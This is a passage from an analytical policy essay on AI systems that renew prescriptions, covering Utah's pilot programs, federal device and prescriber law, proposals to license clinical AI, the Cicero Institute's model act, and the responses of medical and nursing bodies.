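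Better access to care is only a modest argument for AI renewals, because patients must already have seen a clinician to get the prescription, and they can get only a limited number of refills before they need another visit. Renewal pilots therefore help people who have a prescriber they cannot easily reach, and might free some of that prescriber's time for other patients. Nolla's pilot could help people who have no clinician at all, but it is for acne, which is rarely urgent.

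Critics worry that the AI may miss problems a clinician would have noticed. Alan Smith, a family physician who chairs the licensing board, told KSL that when he sees patients after six months, he often finds that their history or situation has changed. He gave the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. A patient may not connect dark stools or tiredness with the drug, and may answer "no" when the AI asks about side effects. Semafor's *Utah becomes first US state to test AI prescriptions* (2026) reported similar concerns about missed warning signs when the state announced the pilot.

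Smith's point is strongest where the physician would have seen the patient. But many physicians renew prescriptions from an inbox, and they would not notice dark stools there either. An AI that asks about bleeding every time might catch more of these cases than these physicians do. Nobody has yet shown this, but it would be easy to test by comparing what the AI and ordinary clinics find in similar patients. The state would have good reason to keep prior approval for drugs such as apixaban, a blood thinner, until someone has run that test.

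### Unsettled federal law

Utah can waive only its own rules. Under federal law, software that advises patients directly cannot use FDA's exemption for decision support, so an AI that interviews a patient and approves a drug looks like a medical device. Doctronic's executives consider such an AI part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. They would not tell KSL whether they had sought FDA's permission. If FDA or a court decided that Doctronic's product was an unauthorized device, the company's agreement with Utah would be no defense.

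FDA has not intervened in the pilots. Its spokesperson told KSL that it had authorized no AI chatbots, and KSL described the agency's current approach as hands-off. But the startup UpDoc announced in June 2026 that FDA had cleared its patient-facing language-model software for managing insulin in type 2 diabetes, according to Digital Health Insights' *With UpDoc clearance, FDA sets path for care augmented by AI* (2026). The clearance covers a narrow task with clinical limits fixed in advance, so companies with similarly narrow products now have a precedent to follow.

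Federal law generally requires a prescription to come from a practitioner licensed to prescribe, and Holland & Knight list this requirement among the constraints that Utah cannot change. The state's solution is to put a licensed physician's name on every order. The office says that a physician approves each refill "either directly or through the protocol" that physicians set for the AI. This resembles the standing orders under which medical assistants phone in refills, except that in a pilot's later phases the named prescriber may know nothing about the patient.

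The federal government is funding work on a more ambitious system. In January 2026 the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health, which pays for high-risk medical research, launched a program called ADVOCATE to develop an AI agent that could help manage heart failure around the clock, including by adjusting medication. A second AI would supervise the first, and the agency wants FDA to authorize the technology. Physicians often prescribe lisinopril for heart failure too, and raising the dose safely requires attention to potassium and kidney function. Utah's renewal pilots forbid any change of dose, so they would provide little evidence about whether an AI can adjust doses safely.

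## Proposals to license AI as a practitioner, and the professions' reply

Each of Utah's agreements covers one company and lasts at most three years. Some researchers and policy groups want a permanent arrangement in which an AI system, or the company running it, would hold a license much as a clinician does. Medical and nursing organizations mostly oppose the idea, although parts of their own policy resemble it.

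### A licensed model in a rural clinic

Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, argue that device regulation suits narrow tools better than language models, which they would license the way states license people. The FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools, mostly for well-defined tasks, whereas a language model will attempt almost anything. Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's institute for health economics, explains that responsibility is also harder to trace with language models because one company may build the model, another adapt it and others add plug-ins. In *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (April 2026), Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel made a similar proposal for systems that work without supervision.

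In an interview with Penn LDI, Bergman described an AI model providing primary care in a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its physicians. The model must first score at least as well as the median recent candidate on all three steps of the US Medical Licensing Examination, and on any relevant specialty exams. It then works in the clinic, supervised like a resident by human clinicians who review its cases. If it performs adequately over a set number of patients, it gets a license for a defined scope of practice in that setting. The license might allow it to take histories and recommend next steps, but not to prescribe without a clinician.

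The lisinopril patient could then have an online visit instead of waiting weeks or driving for hours. The model would check for side effects and recommend a renewal, but a clinician would still have to sign the prescription. A clinic without physicians would have to find one elsewhere, so the first license would help less than the example suggests.

Bressman and his co-authors add local privileges, like those a hospital grants its surgeons. A committee at the health system would decide which of the licensed functions the model may perform there, monitor its results and switch it off if they fell below a threshold. Bergman also wants every institution to test the model on its own patients, because a vendor's good results may not carry over. The main reason for licensing AI is to help clinics that cannot keep a physician, and those clinics, unlike large hospitals, probably can't staff such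 a committee.

The license would expire after one or two years, and the model would retake updated tests annually. Bergman's example ends with renewal, but the earlier proposal also covers discipline. Suppose that in the second year two patients arrive at a hospital with dangerously high potassium, and reviewers find that the model stopped asking patients on lisinopril about potassium supplements after a software update. The clinic could switch the model off the same day. A digital licensing board could put the model on probation, require a patch, or suspend or revoke its license, and would record the case in a public database.

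Under this proposal, the supervising clinician and the institution are liable when the license is restricted or the task is risky. The developer becomes liable as the system gains autonomy, for example in lower-risk tasks. Holding the supervisor liable makes sense if they can catch the model's mistakes, but physicians often missed them in the experiments with planted errors.

### The Cicero Institute's model act

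The Cicero Institute, a conservative think tank in Texas, wrote *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) as a model bill that any state could adopt. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which brings together state legislators and businesses to write model bills, posted a draft for its members to debate. That draft, the *Clinical AI Services Act*, has essentially the same provisions as the Cicero bill.

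Bressman's proposal licenses the system itself, whereas the act licenses the company that runs it. The act's Class A license covers services that a state regulates as medical practice and that do not rely on FDA clearance. Class B covers software that FDA has cleared or approved, and Class C covers therapy, coaching and monitoring that involve no diagnosis. Each license carries a level of autonomy based on what the system does and how serious the patient's condition is.

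| Patient's condition | Informs | Advises | Acts under supervision | Acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | No license | No license | L2 if it orders drugs, tests or devices | L3 |
| Chronic or non-critical | No license | No license | L2 | L3 |
| Critical or time-sensitive | No license | L1 if people rely on it in place of a clinician's judgment | L2 | L3 |

A system that renews lisinopril on its own would need an L3 license. An L2 license requires that a clinician be able to intervene but not that they review each case, so a physician could supervise sixty refills without opening any of them. Systems at either level may prescribe any drug within their approved scope except controlled substances, and could therefore raise the lisinopril dose, which Utah's renewal pilots forbid.

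An app that only advised the patient to double the dose would need no state license, because high blood pressure is a chronic condition. This is a strange gap, since the Cicero Institute promotes the act as a way to control unregulated consumer apps. The rule on critical conditions is better designed. It covers systems that people reasonably rely on as a substitute for clinical judgment, so a sepsis alarm that clinicians follow automatically might need a license even if its maker never intended it to replace their judgment. FDA's fourth criterion, by contrast, depends on the maker's intention.

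New companies start with a provisional license, normally for two years, and the state's licensing director may limit the counties, conditions and number of patients they serve. To get a full license, a company must show that its system performs at least as well as a reasonably prudent human provider. The director has 90 days to decide on a complete application, or 120 if it needs a full ethics review. If the director misses the deadline, a company that swears it meets the minimum requirements automatically gets a provisional license for up to 90 days, so an understaffed agency could let a system start work without checking it.

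The limits on location and patient numbers do not apply to "high-need" patients who consent, including people who are terminally ill, have several chronic conditions or live in an area short of health professionals. These patients may have the most to gain, but many are also the most vulnerable to mistakes. Each needs a physician's referral or attestation, which is a useful safeguard but hard to get for someone who cannot find a physician.

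### Six votes to restrict, none to relax

The governor appoints the act's nine-member advisory board and can remove any member at will. Four members are licensed health care providers, one represents the public, and four have expertise in fields such as AI, health technology, ethics or patient safety. The director makes most decisions, including whether to suspend or revoke a company's license. But a general rule that materially restricts what licensed AI may do needs votes from two-thirds of the board, or six members. The director must also show substantial evidence of a safety risk and show that the rule is the least restrictive way to address it.

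Because a restriction needs a two-thirds vote of the nine-member board, the four providers and the public member could all want one and still lose by one vote. The requirement also covers new benchmarks that would make it materially harder to enter the market, so it could stop the state from raising its standards after discovering a new kind of error. Relaxing the limits needs no such vote. Health care providers hold only four of the nine seats, so the board's membership already prevents them from keeping competitors out by a simple majority. This answers a defense the act's supporters could make of the two-thirds rule, that medical boards have often kept competitors out and that a simple majority would let them do it again.

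The act and the academic proposals use much the same process: a comparison with human performance, a supervised start, a defined scope, regular reports and possible revocation. Both also aim to address the shortage of physicians. Bergman argues that AI assisting clinicians cannot make up for a shortage of tens of thousands of physicians, because the supply of clinicians limits how much such AI can do. He concludes that only systems that work with little or no supervision can add enough capacity.

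They differ mainly over who sets the standard. Bergman wants Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by developers' fees, whose certification would bind every state. States would regulate scope and supervision but would not certify competence. The Cicero act treats clinical AI as medical practice so that states can license it, and the Cicero Institute advertises this as an "Anti-California" strategy for attracting companies. A state that adopts the act must generally accept another state's license unless that state's rules are materially less protective, so companies would have reason to apply first where approval is easiest. The act also presumes that AI services are allowed unless someone identifies a specific risk supported by data, although new applicants must still meet its benchmarks.

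### Bills in Congress and the states

FDA can still treat software as a device even if it is called a professional service, and by its own terms, the act authorizes nothing that federal law expressly prohibits. The Healthy Technology Act of 2025 (H.R. 238), introduced in the House in January 2025, would remove a different obstacle, the federal rule that a prescription must come from a licensed practitioner. AI would count as one if a state had authorized it to prescribe and FDA had cleared, approved or otherwise authorized it. The bill would therefore not help a Class A service that lacks FDA authorization. The House referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee, and it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it before then.

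AFT, a union that represents nurses and other health workers, reports in *Healthcare workers warn* that Cicero's lobbyists have promoted the model act to legislators in Iowa and Idaho, and that Montana could be next. AFT does not report that any state has passed the act. California would have to change AB 1979, which bans AI from performing licensed functions independently, to adopt the act's L3 license.

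### What the professions' bodies want

The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), which represents the boards that license US physicians, adopted a report in April 2024 that holds physicians accountable for their use of AI. Whether they accept or reject its advice, they should be able to give a reason consistent with the standard of care. Following the advice without a reason, such as by signing sixty refills unread, may fall short of that standard even if no patient is harmed. The UK's General Medical Council (GMC), which registers doctors, similarly holds them responsible for the decisions they make when using AI.

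In June 2026 the AMA resolved to seek laws requiring AI tools to work within a physician-led team and "at the direction of the treating physician", according to Awesome Capital's *AMA Adopts Policy Pushing Back on AI Creep in Medicine* (2026). NewsBreak's *AMA targets downcoding, AI licensure* reports that in November the AMA added that AI cannot hold a physician's license. Read literally, the November position does not rule out the Cicero act, which creates a new type of provider instead of making AI a physician. However, the act conflicts with the June policy because an L3 system takes no direction from a treating physician.

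The AMA also published a governance framework in October for AI that performs clinical functions. Kallur, in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, quotes its central principle, that clinical authority should be "earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". The AMA and supporters of licensing such as Bergman largely agree on how a system should gain authority, but disagree about whether any amount of evidence should let it work without a physician in charge.

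Besides the question of who is in charge, nurses have raised concerns about patient care and staffing. Vicky Byrd, who heads the Montana Nurses Association, told AFT that patients have a right to in-person care from people who know them and can answer for their decisions. She also fears that hospitals would have another reason not to invest in safe staffing, especially in rural areas.

### Safety, accountability and professional interest

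The best safety argument is that clinicians notice things nobody asked them to look for. Michael Massey, a resident physician in Maryland, told AFT that during an in-person visit he realized a patient's dementia had progressed further than anyone had recognized. He saw that the man had missed several appointments and arranged for him to return within weeks. A model interviewing the same patient online would have relied on his memory, and he might have told it that he was taking his tablets every day.

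Supporters of licensing can answer that patients of the rural clinic may have no one like Massey to see. Some also expect AI to outperform physicians. TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress* describes a viewpoint in *JAMA* which argues that, in "cognitive medical functions", AI alone will probably provide better care than physicians do, whether or not they use AI. The head of an AI health company and a venture capitalist helped write the viewpoint, and its claim does not cover physical examination. The trials in Nairobi and Boston did not test AI working alone. Bergman's supervised period could provide evidence of how well it does, but only if some reviewers examined the patients, because a reviewer who read only the transcript would also have missed the dementia.

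On accountability, the professions can argue that a license means something because its holder has to face the patient, explain the decision and risk losing a livelihood. Massey overstated the problem when he said he could see no accountability in the Cicero act. The act gives the company a duty of care to its patients, lets them sue it, and requires malpractice insurance, with $1 million per incident and $3 million in total as an example. A patient who follows a consumer chatbot's advice today has much less protection.

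The AMA's own policy supports part of this answer. The AMA's *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (2026), a resolution proposed by members in private practice, reprints an existing policy that developers of autonomous clinical AI must accept liability for the AI's failures. The resolution's own proposal is model legislation to stop the FSMB from enabling independent licenses for AI. In November the AMA also called for vendors to be liable when a defective AI product harms a patient, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. If the company should pay for such failures, requiring it to hold a license and carry insurance is a sensible way to make sure it can.

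Two parts of the Cicero act undermine that accountability, and neither is necessary for licensing AI. The act caps damages for pain and suffering during the provisional period, when the system is least proven, unless the company was grossly negligent or worse. It also bars other licensing boards from disciplining people in ways that restrict reliance on a licensed AI service. A medical board could still act on a physician's independent misconduct, but it might be unable to discipline one who let an L2 system send sixty refills unchecked.

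Professional or financial interest affects both sides. The AMA says a "qualified human" should generally be able to override AI in medical decisions, and defines that person as a licensed physician who could provide the same service without AI. This excludes the California nurse practitioners who may lawfully renew lisinopril on their own, which is hard to justify on safety grounds alone. The Cicero Institute says its act will give investors the certainty they need. The act also waives bans on corporations practicing medicine so that an AI company can hold the license and bill for care. The AMA had just strengthened its opposition to corporate practice (Memphis Medical News, *AMA Strengthens Opposition to Corporate Practice of Medicine*, 2026). The bans protect physicians' control of their practices, but also protect patients from owners who put profit first. The act tries to replace that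 protection for patients with a duty of loyalty to them, a ban on advertising during care and audits of referrals to affiliated businesses.

Massey expects fewer doctors to choose primary care if AI takes over the visits. This is a concern about safety as well as jobs, because clinics would have fewer people to review the model's work, see the patients it hands over and replace it if it fails. Bergman's best answer is that the rural clinic has already lost its physicians. That is a good reason to start there, but a weak reason to allow the same system in a city where it would replace doctors who are still working.

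### Whether a license suits software

Licensing exams are useful for people partly because medical school and residency teach much that the exams do not test. A model can pass without that training. Language models have done well on questions in the style of the licensing exams since 2023, so Bergman's first requirement would probably exclude few leading products. Multiple-choice questions also cannot test whether a model would give the right answer without seeing it listed, which matters because most of the models' errors in the NOHARM study were omissions. Most of the evidence would therefore have to come from the supervised period, which could miss rare errors, as could the early phases of Utah's pilots.

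Copies of a model share its mistakes. Suppose 1,000 family physicians each care for 1,500 patients, and 20 of the physicians do not know that a certain drug combination is dangerous. Their ignorance puts 30,000 patients at risk. If a single model replaces all 1,000 physicians and has a 2% chance of lacking the same knowledge, the expected number of patients at risk is still 30,000, but the actual number is either zero or 1.5 million. A second opinion also loses its value, because another clinic's copy of the model will repeat the mistake, while a patient who doubts one of the 20 physicians will almost certainly find a better-informed one.

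The same uniformity makes a known error easier to fix. One patch could correct the advice for 1.5 million patients in a day, whereas a medical board would have to find and retrain 20 physicians separately. Pooled records might also reveal the error sooner. Regulators could gain more of the benefit with less risk by raising the number of patients gradually as results came in. The Cicero act allows such limits under a provisional license, but a full license permits practice throughout the state.

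Updates are a further problem because software can change overnight, much faster than a physician's practice does. In the rural clinic, an update might remove the model's question about potassium supplements a week after the model passes its annual test. The Cicero act requires companies to keep an unalterable copy of each version for two years so that regulators can replay what happened to a patient. But it exempts components the company cannot access, such as another firm's language model. The company behind a product built like Penda's AI Consult could preserve its own instructions but not the OpenAI model that received them. A board could instead borrow the FDA's approach to the retinal test and define in advance which changes require a new review. It could also rerun a set of difficult cases before every release.

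Suspending a license protects patients from a bad practitioner and warns others. The warning has no effect on software, but it will affect the software's maker if the penalty is large compared with what the maker earns. Protecting patients is harder when many depend on the same system. Colleagues can absorb a suspended physician's 1,500 patients, but suspending a model could leave 1.5 million people without care at once, so a board might hesitate even when the evidence was clear. The Cicero act requires a plan for closure and the transfer of records within 72 hours, but the rural clinic would still have nobody to read them. A license for such a clinic should require a backup, such as remote clinicians under contract or a second system built on a different model.

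A board that revokes a license also has to decide what the revocation covers. The company could offer the same model under a new product name, and other companies' licensed products might have the same flaw because they use the same model. The public database that Bressman and his co-authors propose would help only if it identified the underlying model as well as the product.
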